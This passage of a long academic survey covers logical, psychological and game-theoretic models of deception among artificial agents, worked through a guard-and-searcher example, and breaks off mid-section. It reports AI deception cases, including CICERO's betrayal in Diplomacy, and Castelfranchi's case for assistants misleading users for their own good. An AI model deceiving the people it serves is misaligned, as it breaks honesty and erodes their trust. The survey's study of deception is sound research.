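# Modelling deception among artificial agents: logic, strategy, dialogue, embodiment and the search for one framework

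## What deception is and what a model of it must represent

The study of deception among artificial agents is part of artificial intelligence and has roots in philosophy, psychology and game theory. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives, decides and acts, such as a program, a robot or a person. Researchers model deception to understand how one agent can make another believe something false, and what happens to a group when many of its members try to deceive. Some write their models as formulas, others as programs. They do not all mean the same thing by "deception", and a small invented example is enough to show the differences.

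A guard knows that there are supplies in the West depot and none in the East depot. A searcher does not know this and has time to check only one depot. The guard wants the searcher to choose East and has several ways to encourage that. The guard can say "The supplies are in the East depot", or can say truthfully "A truck unloaded at East this morning" and leave out that the same truck carried everything on to West at noon. The guard can also walk towards East with a bunch of keys, without speaking, or stand still and say nothing while the searcher reads an outdated sign on the East depot's door.

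### Lies, bullshit, misleading truths and silence

Only the spoken falsehood is a lie in the traditional sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The guard believes the remark about the truck, so it is not a lie. Philosophers call this kind of true but misleading statement a palter. The walk is not a statement, because a statement needs conventional signs such as words or an agreed gesture. Silence is not one either, unless the two parties have agreed beforehand that it stands for an answer.

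Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there and the soldiers catch him. The prisoner lied but deceived nobody about the hiding place. The guard would be in the same position if a colleague had moved the supplies to East overnight. A model must therefore represent separately where the supplies are, where the guard believes they are, and where the searcher believes they are.

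Taken literally, the traditional definition of lying rules out lying to a machine, because the speaker must believe the addressee is a person. The encyclopedia entry lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the things nobody can lie to. Modellers of artificial agents have to relax this condition and accept as an addressee any agent that forms beliefs from messages. Some philosophers also drop the definition's requirement that the speaker intend to deceive. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who denies cheating to a dean. The student does not hope to convince the dean, but denies it because the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson counts the denial as a lie. His critics reply that the student either does intend to deceive or is not vouching for the statement.

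Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for statements that the speaker makes without knowing enough to tell whether they are true. The guard knows where the supplies are, so he cannot bullshit about their location. A second guard who has just come on duty and doesn't know the location might say "East" to seem well informed, and would be just as content to say "West". Caminada connects the difference between lying and bullshitting to incentives. A financial adviser on commission has a reason to mislead clients about particular products, while one who charges by the hour has a reason only to appear knowledgeable.

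Caminada reserves "deception" for correct information that leads the hearer to a wrong inference. His example is a person who wants a friend to visit for the weekend and truthfully reports that the newspaper predicts good weather, but withholds the far more reliable television forecast of rain. This works because people reason by default, drawing conclusions that further information can overturn. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Withholding information can therefore leave the hearer with wrong conclusions, whereas in classical logic, where new premises never cancel old conclusions, it only leaves the hearer with fewer. This is why the guard's half-story about the truck can mislead as a lie would.

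Caminada's sense is narrower than the usual one, which also includes lies and wordless acts. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkadi (2024) quotes a much wider list that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan drew up in 1977. The list covers four effects on the target, the agent the deceiver means to mislead, and the deceiver can either cause each effect or allow it to happen.

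| Effect on the searcher | The guard causes it | The guard allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Says "East" | Lets the searcher read the outdated sign |
| Keeps a false belief | Says "You're right" to a searcher who has begun to doubt that it is East | Hears the searcher name East and says nothing |
| Loses a true belief | Says that a crew emptied West last night | Does not correct a colleague who says so by mistake |
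| Fails to gain a true belief | Takes the label off the West depot | Leaves the label lying where the wind blew it |

A searcher who loses a true belief, or never gains it, can be merely ignorant rather than mistaken. An ignorant searcher who tosses a coin still finds the supplies half the time, while one who firmly believes they are in East never does. Philosophers disagree about whether causing ignorance is enough for deception.

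Sarkadi objects to the list for a different reason. Following the communication researcher Timothy Levine, he argues that it names ways of deceiving without explaining what they have in common. He instead adopts what he calls a functional definition: deception is the intentional process by which one agent, the deceiver, tries to make another, the target, believe something the deceiver believes is false, in order to reach some further goal. This definition covers the guard's lie, the truck remark and the walk. It also covers the silence if the guard keeps quiet so that the old sign will mislead. It excludes removing the label when this only leaves the searcher guessing.

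### The dispute over intention

Sarkadi holds that deception must be intentional, and many philosophers agree. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Intention distinguishes deception from error. A guard who misreads the inventory and sends the searcher to East in good faith causes a false belief but does not deceive the searcher.

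Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, begin with cases that show why requiring intention is too strict. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* flash the mating signal of another species and eat the males that answer. Biologists call this deception, though fireflies presumably form no intentions about anyone's beliefs. To separate deception from error without requiring intention, Artiga and Paternotte use function, meaning the effect that explains why a thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. On their account, a state is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation or to keep a piece of information from the target, and it succeeds in doing so. The function can come from a designer's purpose or from natural selection. A capuchin monkey that gives the predator alarm by mistake misinforms its group, but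 this is an error rather than deception, since such calls exist because they carried true warnings often enough. Most biological definitions require that the deceiver gain and the target lose. Artiga and Paternotte reject this requirement because people tell white lies that help the hearer and sometimes leave the teller worse off.

"Functional" thus has two meanings in this literature. Sarkadi cites Artiga and Paternotte in support of a functional definition, but his own definition includes intention, whereas they treat intention as only one way a behaviour can get its function. Birch (2019) and Fallis and Lewis (2021) objected to Artiga and Paternotte's account, and *Deception as mimicry* answers these objections by treating deception as a kind of mimicry. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends the approach to people who mislead without intending to.

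Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, call an AI system deceptive if it regularly leads others into false beliefs as a means to some end other than truth. In the preprint, *AI Deception* (2023), they explain that a system need not literally have beliefs or goals. They look for regular behaviour that would count as deceptive in a human and that arises because the system optimises for something other than truth. One of their main cases is CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance game Diplomacy and tried to train to be largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England support against any such invasion, and then told Germany that the attack could begin.

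This definition is broad enough that Park and colleagues also apply it to language models that repeat common misconceptions because they imitate human text. Artiga and Paternotte's account seems to exclude this case, since misinforming readers does not explain why the models imitate human text. Researchers in social robotics have also disagreed about whether deception must be intentional. Sorell and Draper (2017) hold that it requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", while Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) count it as deception whenever a person comes to believe that a robot cares about them, even if nobody intended that belief.

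Now suppose that the guard is a robot. Its trainers rewarded it each time a searcher left empty-handed, and it has learned to roll towards East whenever someone approaches. If nothing inside it represents what the searcher believes, it does not deceive by Sarkadi's definition. It does by Park and colleagues' definition, and also by Artiga and Paternotte's if training counts as the kind of history that gives a behaviour its function. The behavioural reading is easier to use for judging a finished system, because nobody has to settle first whether the machine has beliefs. But it does not explain how a deceiver finds an act that will work on a particular target, which many of the models address. Some formalisms define belief and intention through behaviour, and are meant to serve both purposes.

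### Agents that model other minds

To explain the guard's choice, a model has to represent some of the guard's internal state. One common design is the BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The guard believes the supplies are in West, desires that the searcher fail to find them and, after weighing the options, intends to say "East".

The guard also needs a theory of mind, which is an agent's model of another agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Its order is how deeply these are nested. A guard with a first-order theory of mind thinks the searcher believes what people say, and so says "East". A guard with a second-order theory of mind thinks the searcher thinks the guard is trying to mislead, and so may do better to say "West" and count on the searcher's disbelief. This double bluff is an attempt to deceive, but it is not a lie because the statement is truthful.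 If the searcher reasons one step deeper, the statement reveals where the supplies are. Sarkadi doubts that deeper nesting is always worth the effort. People can nest beliefs only so far, and a deceiver may gain more by exploiting something the target does not know it does not know.

Psychologists have offered rival accounts of how people model minds. According to theory-theory, the guard holds beliefs about the searcher, such as that the searcher trusts signs. According to simulation theory, the guard uses its own mind to imitate the searcher's reasoning. Sarkadi prefers a hybrid in which the deceiver takes the target's beliefs, desires and intentions as premises and reasons from them as the target would. Simulation is useful for the truck remark because a guard who plans to mislead with the truth must foresee a conclusion that the searcher has not yet drawn.

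A model of two minds still leaves out the society in which they interact. An agent society consists of many agents that interact repeatedly under shared rules, and researchers call it hybrid when it includes both people and machines. Searchers in such a society can share what a guard told them, so if the guard has sent several of them to the wrong depot, the next one will trust the guard less.

### What modellers borrow from psychology

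Sarkadi builds on three theories of how people deceive in conversation. He sets aside research on outward signs of lying, such as fleeting facial expressions, because these signs help people detect deception only slightly better than chance.

In Interpersonal Deception Theory, which Burgoon and colleagues proposed in 1996, deceiving puts a cognitive load on the speaker. A higher load produces more leakage, meaning cues that contradict the message. Speakers with more communicative skill manage the load better and leak less. Sarkadi's agent models combine this skill with the target's trust in the deceiver.

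Information Manipulation Theory 2 (McCornack and colleagues, 2014) is about how speakers select information. A speaker chooses the parts of what they know that will convey the meaning they want, and the hearer reconstructs a whole from those parts. The truck remark works through the hearer's reconstruction.

In Truth-Default Theory, which Levine proposed in the same year, people believe what others tell them unless something in the context makes them suspicious. The searcher will therefore usually believe the guard who says "East", but fresh tyre tracks outside West might raise suspicion.

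The theories disagree about cognitive load, which makes them harder to combine. Interpersonal Deception Theory treats it as a crucial factor in whether deception succeeds, whereas proponents of Information Manipulation Theory 2 argue that lying takes no more mental effort than telling the truth. A modeller who quantifies the effort of lying must choose between these views.

### Origins and divisions of the field

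The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted in *Artificial liars* (2000) that computers would deceive people and each other on purpose, sometimes with good intentions. Most of the examples in his abstract *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* involve deception for a purpose that the designer or owner could endorse. A database may have to give an unauthorised user a wrong answer and a cover story to protect a secret. A bidding agent should not reveal how much its owner would pay. A personal assistant might mislead its user for the user's own good, much as doctors say little about side effects to avoid discouraging patients. CICERO fits the prediction less well, since its developers had tried to make it honest.

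Two years later, Castelfranchi and Tan (2002), in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, called for a theory covering both trust and deception, because artificial agents must judge whether the people they deal with are trustworthy. They noted that there were fewer theories of deception than of trust. The imbalance lasted. Sarkadi searched the titles and abstracts of AI publications from 2000 onwards and found 1,480 that mention deception and 10,493 that mention trust, a ratio of about one to seven. He made the chart on 13 January 2022, so it covers almost none of that year and none of the later wave of work on language models. Counting mentions is also a rough measure, because a paper can mention either term without modelling it.

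Sarkadi sorts the research into six groups: deception in agent societies, its logic, its strategies, the reasoning behind it, the engineering of deceptive agents, and embodied agents such as robots. His summary table adds ethics. Masters, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising Deception in AI*, use five categories instead: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing. These mostly describe what a deceiver does, whereas Sarkadi's mostly describe how researchers study it, so work on the same kind of deception can fall into different groups of his. For example, the guard's walk towards East could count as tricking no matter who performs it, but Sarkadi would put a path-planning program that computes the walk under strategies and an experiment with a physical robot under embodiment. A more recent survey, *AI Deception* (2025), which shares its title with Park and colleagues'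 survey, distinguishes three levels: behavioural signalling, internal process deception and goal-environment exploitation.

Sarkadi's division is the most useful for comparing models, because work within a group tends to share tools and therefore omissions. In his assessment, the logic-based models are rigorous about what a message communicates but do not represent degrees of trust or theory of mind. The strategic models can find a deceiver's best move but usually leave the agents' changing knowledge implicit. Robots act in front of real observers but have very limited reasoning and communication.

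## Logical models: what a lie does to beliefs

Logicians model belief with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The depot example needs only two. In the West world, which is the actual one, the supplies are in West, and in the East world they are in East. An arrow from one world to another means that an agent in the first considers the second possible. The guard can tell the two worlds apart, so at each world the guard has one arrow, which loops back to it. The searcher cannot tell them apart, so at each world the searcher has two arrows, one back to that world and one to the other.

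Let $e$ stand for "the supplies are in East" and $\neg e$ for its negation. An agent believes a sentence at a world if the sentence is true in every world that the agent's arrows reach from there. At the West world, one of the searcher's arrows reaches a world where $e$ is false and the other reaches a world where $e$ is true. So $B_s e$ (the searcher believes $e$) and $B_s \neg e$ are both false, and the searcher has no opinion. The guard's only arrow reaches the West world, so $B_g \neg e$ is true. Following one agent's arrows and then another's gives beliefs about beliefs. In every world the searcher's arrows reach, the guard has the right belief, so the searcher believes that the guard knows where the supplies are.

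Logicians usually put three conditions on the arrows. Every world must have at least one arrow leading out of it, which keeps agents from believing contradictions. The other two conditions ensure that agents know what they believe and what they don't. The result is an epistemic logic, a formal language for describing who knows or believes what. It is heavily idealised, because its agents believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs.

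### Formulas for dishonesty

Caminada defines lying as uttering a sentence that the speaker knows is false, and bullshit as uttering one that the speaker knows neither to be true nor to be false. In standard epistemic logic nobody can know a falsehood, so Sartre's prisoner, who was wrong about where his comrade was hiding, does not lie by this definition. In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) tested formal definitions against conditions that most philosophers accept. He rejects Caminada's definition of lying because it mentions neither a hearer nor an intention to deceive. The first definition of lying to pass his test was one that Sakama and others published in 2010.

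In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) place that definition in a larger logic. Besides belief, it has operators for what agent $a$ intends ($I_a$) and what $a$ communicates to $b$ ($C_{ab}$). The sign $\land$ means "and".

| Act | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | $C_{ab}\sigma \land B_a\neg\sigma \land I_aB_b\sigma$ | The guard says "East" so that the searcher will believe it |
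| Bullshit | $C_{ab}\sigma \land \neg B_a\sigma \land \neg B_a\neg\sigma$ | A new guard, who has no idea, says "East" |
| Withholding | $\neg C_{ab}\sigma \land B_a\sigma \land I_a\neg B_b\sigma$ | The guard does not mention West, so that the searcher will not believe it |

Sakama and colleagues use these formulas to prove how the acts relate. Adding one lie to an otherwise sincere message makes the whole message a lie. A speaker who lies that the supplies are in East also withholds the information that they are in West. A speaker who tries to make a hearer believe something must be sincere, lying or bullshitting, and can be only one of these about the same sentence.

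Less obviously, two pieces of bullshit can together make a lie. Suppose a new guard knows that only one of this morning's two trucks was loaded, but not which. "The first truck was loaded" and "The second truck was loaded" are then each bullshit. But a guard who says both and wants the searcher to believe both has lied, because the guard believes they are not both true.

In this logic, agents are aware of their own beliefs and intentions, so liars always believe that they are lying. The robot guard that learned to roll towards East without representing anyone's beliefs therefore cannot lie. A human guard could perhaps lie by walking towards East with the keys, because Sakama and colleagues allow communication without words. Philosophers who think a lie requires a statement would disagree.

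Some liars cannot expect the hearer to believe what they say. Suppose a crime boss discovers that one of his men works for the FBI and tells him there are no informants in the gang. The man knows this is false, so the boss can only want him to think that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues give such lies a second formula, with $I_aB_bB_a\sigma$ in place of $I_aB_b\sigma$. Heidenreich counts this kind of intention as a defect in O'Neill's 2003 definition, and so disagrees with Sakama and colleagues about whether the boss's remark is a proper lie.

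### A true remark that misleads

Let $t$ stand for the guard's true remark, "A truck unloaded at East this morning". It misleads a searcher who believes that supplies are wherever trucks unload, which makes $B_s(t \to e)$ true. Sakama and colleagues call this kind of remark a half-truth. Their formula for it, with the guard and the searcher put in, is

$$C_{gs}t \land B_g t \land I_gB_s t \land \neg B_gB_s e \land B_gB_s(t \to e) \land B_g\neg e \land \neg C_{gs}\neg e \land I_gB_s e$$

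The first three parts make the remark sincere, because the guard says $t$, believes it and wants the searcher to believe it. The guard does not think the searcher already believes $e$, but does think the searcher would infer $e$ from $t$. The guard also believes $e$ is false, does not say so, and intends the searcher to believe $e$. If the searcher accepts $t$, $e$ follows, although nobody has said it. The formula does not explain how a program could find such a remark, a problem that models of dialogue address.

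The arrow in $t \to e$ is the ordinary "if" of classical logic, in which a further remark never cancels a conclusion. The searcher therefore keeps conclusions that a real person might drop. Sakama and colleagues say that two half-truths aimed at the same false conclusion need not combine into a bigger one, because the second may block the inference that the first invites. People do reason like that, but their claim does not follow from the definition, because the logic is classical.

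Caminada's account of deception in terms of arguments handles this better. A deceiver presents a selection of his own arguments that changes which arguments the hearer accepts. A reasoner accepts an argument after rejecting every argument that attacks it, and rejects an argument after accepting one that attacks it. Suppose the searcher argues that the supplies are in West because they were there last week. The guard attacks this argument by mentioning the truck that unloaded at East, and the searcher gives it up. The guard withholds a third argument, that the truck carried everything on to West, which attacks the second and would restore the first.

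Caminada uses the same formal tools to define degrees of knowledge. If two people agree, the one who can defend the shared position against more objections is more knowledgeable. Bullshit then comes in degrees too, and a claim that rests on one plausible reason is closer to bullshit than the same claim from someone who has considered the counterarguments.

### Self-deception and successful deception

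The speaker and the hearer can be the same agent. A guard who believes that the supplies are in West might write in a private diary that they are in East, hoping to come to believe it. Sakama and colleagues prove that lying to oneself is contradictory for a "rationally balanced" agent, meaning one who does not intend to stop believing what he believes. Intending to believe that the supplies are in East includes intending not to believe that they are in West, and a balanced guard cannot intend that. Withholding information from oneself fails for a similar reason. Bullshitting oneself is possible, because a balanced guard who has no idea where the supplies are could talk himself into believing they are in East without giving up an existing belief.

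All these definitions depend only on the speaker's state and act. Sakama and colleagues reserve "deception" for dishonesty that succeeds, a narrower usage than Sarkadi's. They sketch it with a causal connective, so that $\mathrm{LIE}_{gs}(e) \Rightarrow B_s e$ means that the guard's lie causes the searcher to believe $e$. They write similar formulas for bullshit, withholding and half-truths.

The causal link excludes cases that a simpler definition counts as deception. Under O'Neill's definition, a speaker deceives a hearer if the speaker believes a sentence is false and intends the hearer to believe it, and the hearer does believe it. By that definition, a guard who was about to speak but never did still deceives a searcher who has just read the outdated sign. But Sakama and colleagues only sketch the causal connective here, and do not model how the searcher's beliefs change.

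### The lying update

Dynamic epistemic logic treats a message as an operation that turns one arrangement of worlds and arrows into another. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) uses this logic to model one agent lying to another.

The speaker's prior belief determines whether a message is a lie, a truthful announcement or a bluff. To lie that $e$, the guard must believe $\neg e$. If the guard believed $e$, the same message would be a truthful announcement, even if $e$ were false. If the guard believed neither, it would be a bluff, which is van Ditmarsch's word for roughly what Caminada calls bullshit. Van Ditmarsch leaves the speaker's intention out of the model. He also does not require the hearer to find the lie credible, since the speaker may not know whether the hearer will.

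The guard now says "East". The searcher loses every arrow to a world where the guard does not believe $e$, which here is the West world. Both worlds and all the guard's arrows remain. The searcher's only arrow from the West world now leads to the East world, so at the West world $B_s e$ is true although $e$ is false, and $B_g \neg e$ is still true. The searcher also believes that the guard believes $e$, because the guard believes it in the only world the searcher still considers possible.

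The best-known logic of announcements deletes worlds instead of arrows, which works for true messages, but a lie would delete the actual world. A simpler logic of lying deletes arrows but treats the liar as an outsider whose message reaches every agent in the model. If the guard is one of those agents, he loses his only arrow at the West world and believes his own lie. To avoid this, van Ditmarsch gives the speaker and hearer different updates.

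The update fails if the searcher already believes that the supplies are in West. At the West world, this searcher's only arrow loops back to that world, and the lie removes it. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds its arrows reach, so a searcher with no arrows left believes $e$, $\neg e$ and every other sentence. The same thing happens when someone corrects a successful lie. A searcher who has come to believe that the supplies are in East has one arrow, to the East world, and a well-informed colleague who truthfully says "West" removes it.

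Van Ditmarsch offers two repairs. A sceptical hearer accepts a message only if it is consistent with what the hearer already believes, and otherwise ignores it. A revising hearer always accepts the message and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it. Revision requires a model that ranks worlds by plausibility, so that a searcher who believes West can still switch to the East world. *Dynamics of lying* gives two versions each of the credulous, sceptical and revising hearers, one for a liar outside the model and one for a liar inside it.

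| Hearer | Has no opinion; guard says "East" | Believes West; guard says "East" | Believes East after the lie; colleague says "West" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes East | Believes everything | Believes everything |
| Sceptical | Believes East | Still believes West | Still believes East |
| Revising | Believes East | Believes East | Believes West |

The repairs keep the searcher's beliefs consistent but don't make them sensible. The sceptical searcher sticks with whoever spoke first, while the revising one sides with whoever spoke last. The characters in the film *The Invention of Lying*, which van Ditmarsch discusses, are of the second kind, and they commiserate with a man who says he has only one arm while he gestures with both. None of these hearers considers what the speaker stands to gain. *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Sietsma, 2012) uses the opposite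 rule to analyse games such as Liar's Dice, so that hearers never believe an announcement.

### Lies about beliefs, and lies that become true

The guard could also say, "The supplies are in East and you don't believe it." No consistent searcher can believe this, because anyone who believed the first half would know the second half was false. Van Ditmarsch counts the lie as successful if the searcher comes to believe the first half. A lie can therefore succeed without the hearer believing the whole sentence.

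A lie about what one knows can become true during the conversation. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch adapts, Anne and Bill each privately learn a whole number, zero or higher, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. Bill does not know hers either, since it could be 2 or 4, but he says, "I know your number."

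Anne knows that Bill has 1 or 3. He would know her number only if he had 1, because she would then have 0 or 2, and with 0 she would have known his number at once. She concludes that he has 1 and announces, honestly but wrongly, that she knows his number. If she had 4, Bill could only have 3 or 5, and she could not have believed him. Bill therefore learns from her answer that she has 2, and his claim to know her number is now true.

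In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016) study sentences that are false until someone announces them. They do not model the speaker, and they call any false announcement a lie. Suppose the undecided searcher hears, "The supplies are in East, or you believe they are." Both halves are false at the West world, but the first half is true at the East world. The update removes the arrows to the West world, where the sentence is false, so the searcher comes to believe that the supplies are in East, which makes the second half true. The searcher's beliefs are consistent, but still wrong about the supplies.

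"You believe the supplies are in East" also becomes true when the undecided searcher hears it, but only because the searcher then believes everything. The sentence is false in both worlds, so the update removes every arrow. To exclude such cases, Ågotnes and colleagues concentrate on lies that the hearer considers possible beforehand. They prove that under the usual conditions on belief, some sentences become true whenever someone announces them falsely. Without those conditions, the only such sentences are ones that are never false. For any sequence of true and false, however long, there is a situation in which some sentence takes those values in turn as someone keeps announcing it.

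In all these cases the announcement changes only beliefs. Ågotnes and colleagues contrast them with a Chinese legend in which an enemy carves "Pang Juan dies under this tree" into a trunk. The general Pang Juan lights a torch to read it, and the light reveals him to soldiers lying in ambush. The researchers decide that the legend does not fit their definition, because he would have died whatever the words were. In another of their examples, two friends are hesitating about going to a party. Someone falsely tells each of them that the other is going, so both go. The content of this lie does matter, but modelling the outcome requires adding a second operation to the logic, which changes facts as well as beliefs.

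### Degrees of trust

Sarkadi complained that logical models represent neither theory of mind nor degrees of trust. The complaint about theory of mind is too harsh, since the half-truth formula includes the guard's belief about what the searcher would infer, but the formula does not explain where the guard gets that belief.

Logicians have also represented trust, though often as all or nothing. In Liau's definition, as Sakama and colleagues describe it, the searcher trusts the guard about a sentence if the searcher believes that the guard would say it only if he believed it, and would believe it only if it were true. Baltag and Smets, whose work they also discuss, let a hearer consider it more plausible that the speaker is telling the truth than lying. This ranks the two possibilities but does not measure how much more plausible one is than the other.

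Sakama and colleagues propose their own ordering in maxims that tell artificial agents never to lie if bullshit would achieve the goal, never to lie or bullshit if withholding information would, and to prefer a half-truth to all three. If every agent followed these maxims, others could still trust an agent not to lie after catching it telling a half-truth, but after catching it lying they could not trust it at all.

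None of these models represents the searcher's belief as a number that changes with experience. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) uses such a number to study partial lies, in which the speaker thinks the statement more likely false than true but is not certain. A guard who is 70 per cent sure of West and says "East" tells a partial lie. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, the same remark is a lie if 70 per cent is enough for belief and bullshit if it is not.

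Krauss proposed a broader test in 2017, under which speakers lie if they expect a trusting hearer to end up further from the degree of confidence they consider right. A forecaster who thinks rain is 51 per cent likely, and announces rain expecting the audience's confidence to rise from 50 to 80 per cent, is lying by this test. Trpin and colleagues agree that the forecaster deserves blame but do not call this lying. They add that the test misses some real lies. If the searcher is already certain of East, a guard who lies by saying "East" does not make the searcher's belief any worse.

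In their simulation, a magician picks one of eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and tosses it 500 times. Before each toss he predicts the result. A player tries to work out which coin it is from the tosses and the predictions. The player's trust in the magician is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{correct predictions} + 1}{\text{all predictions} + 2}$$

The player's trust in the magician, $\tau$, starts at 0.5. If the magician keeps saying "tails" and the coin lands tails three times, trust rises to 0.8. If seven heads follow while he still says "tails", it falls to 0.33. For a coin that lands heads with probability $h$, the player assumes that the magician says "heads" with probability $\tau h + (1-\tau)(1-h)$. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is one half for every coin, so the player ignores the prediction. Below 0.5, the player treats the prediction as evidence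 for the opposite outcome.

Trpin and colleagues ran 363,000 simulations with different coins, styles of lying and inclinations to lie. In the longer term, partial lies left the player with less accurate beliefs than outright lies did. The formulas explain why. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and the magician always says "tails". He is right about three times in ten, so trust settles near 0.3 and each "tails" counts as weak evidence for heads. As this evidence accumulates, the formulas lead the player to favour the coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. If the coin always lands heads, however, a magician who always says "tails" soon loses the player's trust, and his predictions then point to the right coin.

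An honest magician who always says "heads" about the 70 per cent coin does the same harm. Trust settles near 0.7, and the formula gives each prediction the same weight as before. Trpin and colleagues also found that partial lies and their honest counterparts had almost identical effects. The damage therefore seems to come more from flat statements about uncertain events, which the player keeps counting as new evidence, than from dishonesty. They present their result as a hypothesis to test on people, who may defend themselves differently from an ideal reasoner.

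Sarkadi is right, then, that the logics lack a measure of trust that changes with a speaker's record. But the trust score $\tau$ only records how often the magician was right, so a guard who misreads the inventory in good faith loses trust as fast as one who lies. Liau's definition, by contrast, separates honesty from competence. The player also has no beliefs about what the magician believes or wants.

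## Game-theoretic models: when misleading another agent pays

A score for how often a speaker has been right leaves out what the speaker wants. Game theorists represent what players want by giving each player a payoff for every outcome, and they assume that players try to maximise their own payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by switching alone. The depot case is a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player acts on it. Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them does not itself lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything.

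### Why opponents ignore each other's talk

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two depots, East or West, holds the supplies. The guard sees how it lands, but the searcher knows only that the odds are even. The guard says "East" or "West", and the searcher then opens one depot. A searcher who finds the supplies wins a point from the guard, and one who doesn't loses a point to the guard. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

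Let $a$ be the probability that the guard says "East" when the supplies are in West, and $b$ the probability that he says it when they are in East. A searcher who knows both numbers, and makes the best use of them, finds the supplies with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

A guard who always lies has $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the searcher beats him every time by doing the opposite of what he says. A guard who always tells the truth does just as badly. The guard can hold the searcher to one half only by making $a$ and $b$ equal, so that what he says doesn't depend on where the supplies are. For example, he could always say "East", or toss his own coin to decide what to say.

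Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains that any information in the message would help the receiver and therefore hurt the sender, so the sender does better to remove it. This leads to a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the message. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, mention a similar result for zero-sum games in which the deceiver can distort a signal. The deceiver does best to distort it completely, so that the target learns nothing.

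A guard who always says "East" lies half the time. Some searchers will happen to go there and find nothing, but the lie does not give them a false belief, because they correctly believe the odds are even. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, therefore defines deception separately from lying. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. If the receiver's beliefs do not depend on the message, no message is deceptive.

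Under this definition, rational players can still deceive each other in games where the signal is an action that affects payoffs, not just talk. A poker player who bets heavily on a poor hand may make a rational opponent fold, because heavy bets usually go with good hands. Sobel also discusses Hendricks and McAfee's model of feints, in which an attacker divides forces between two fronts and the defender gets an unreliable glimpse of the division. The attacker sometimes sends forces to the less valuable front to draw the defender there. The defender still learns something from the glimpse, because forces sent to the less valuable front are wasted if the feint fails. The guard's walk towards East would be a feint of this kind if it left West unprotected.

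The defender is sometimes wrong about a particular attack but not on average. When a rational defender thinks an attack on one front is 70 per cent likely, it comes there 70 per cent of the time. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani reserve the word "deception" for beliefs that conflict with how the other players really behave, so they do not count the defender's errors as deception. Equilibrium rules out such conflicting beliefs. On either definition, a guard cannot systematically fool a rational searcher who knows the game.

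### Partly shared interests lead to vagueness

The guard has more reason to inform someone who wants nearly the same thing as he does. Suppose he reports to his employer how full the West depot is, as a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely beforehand. The employer then chooses a staffing level $y$ and wants it to match the stock exactly. The guard always wants slightly more help, so his ideal is $\theta + 0.1$. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between $y$ and that player's ideal.

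Exact reports cannot work here because, if the employer believed them, a guard whose depot was half full would report 0.6. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, below 0.3 and above 0.3. The employer responds to each report with the midpoint of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65.

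The boundary is at a stock of 0.3, where the guard is indifferent between the two reports because his ideal staffing level, 0.4, is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. Just below that stock he prefers the low report, and just above it the high one. By the same reasoning, with any number of intervals, each must be longer than the one before by four times the bias. Here the difference is 0.4, so two intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. Three do not fit, because their lengths would add up to more than 1 even if the first were zero. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two do not fit, and the guard's report conveys nothing about the stock.

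The employer's belief is vague but not false, since a depot reported as above 0.3 really is above 0.3. But the vagueness can still lead to a worse choice. If the stock is 0.31, the guard makes the high report and the employer chooses 0.65, although 0.15 would have been closer. Sobel calls such a message damaging. The vagueness also hurts the guard, whose average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the employer could see the stock. He would do better if he could commit to reporting the exact level, but once he knows the level he has a reason to exaggerate.

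The theory does not determine which words the guard uses. He could say "nearly full" whenever the stock was above 0.3, and an employer who expected this would understand "above 0.3". Most of these statements would be false, but they would not mislead the employer, just as inflated letters of recommendation do not mislead readers who all discount them.

### People believe more than they should

In a 2010 experiment that Crawford describes, Wang, Spezio and Camerer had people play a game of this kind. The sender saw the true number, from 1 to 5, and sent the receiver a number from the same range. The receiver then chose a number and did best by matching the true number. The sender did best if the receiver's choice was 0, 1 or 2 above the true number, depending on the treatment.

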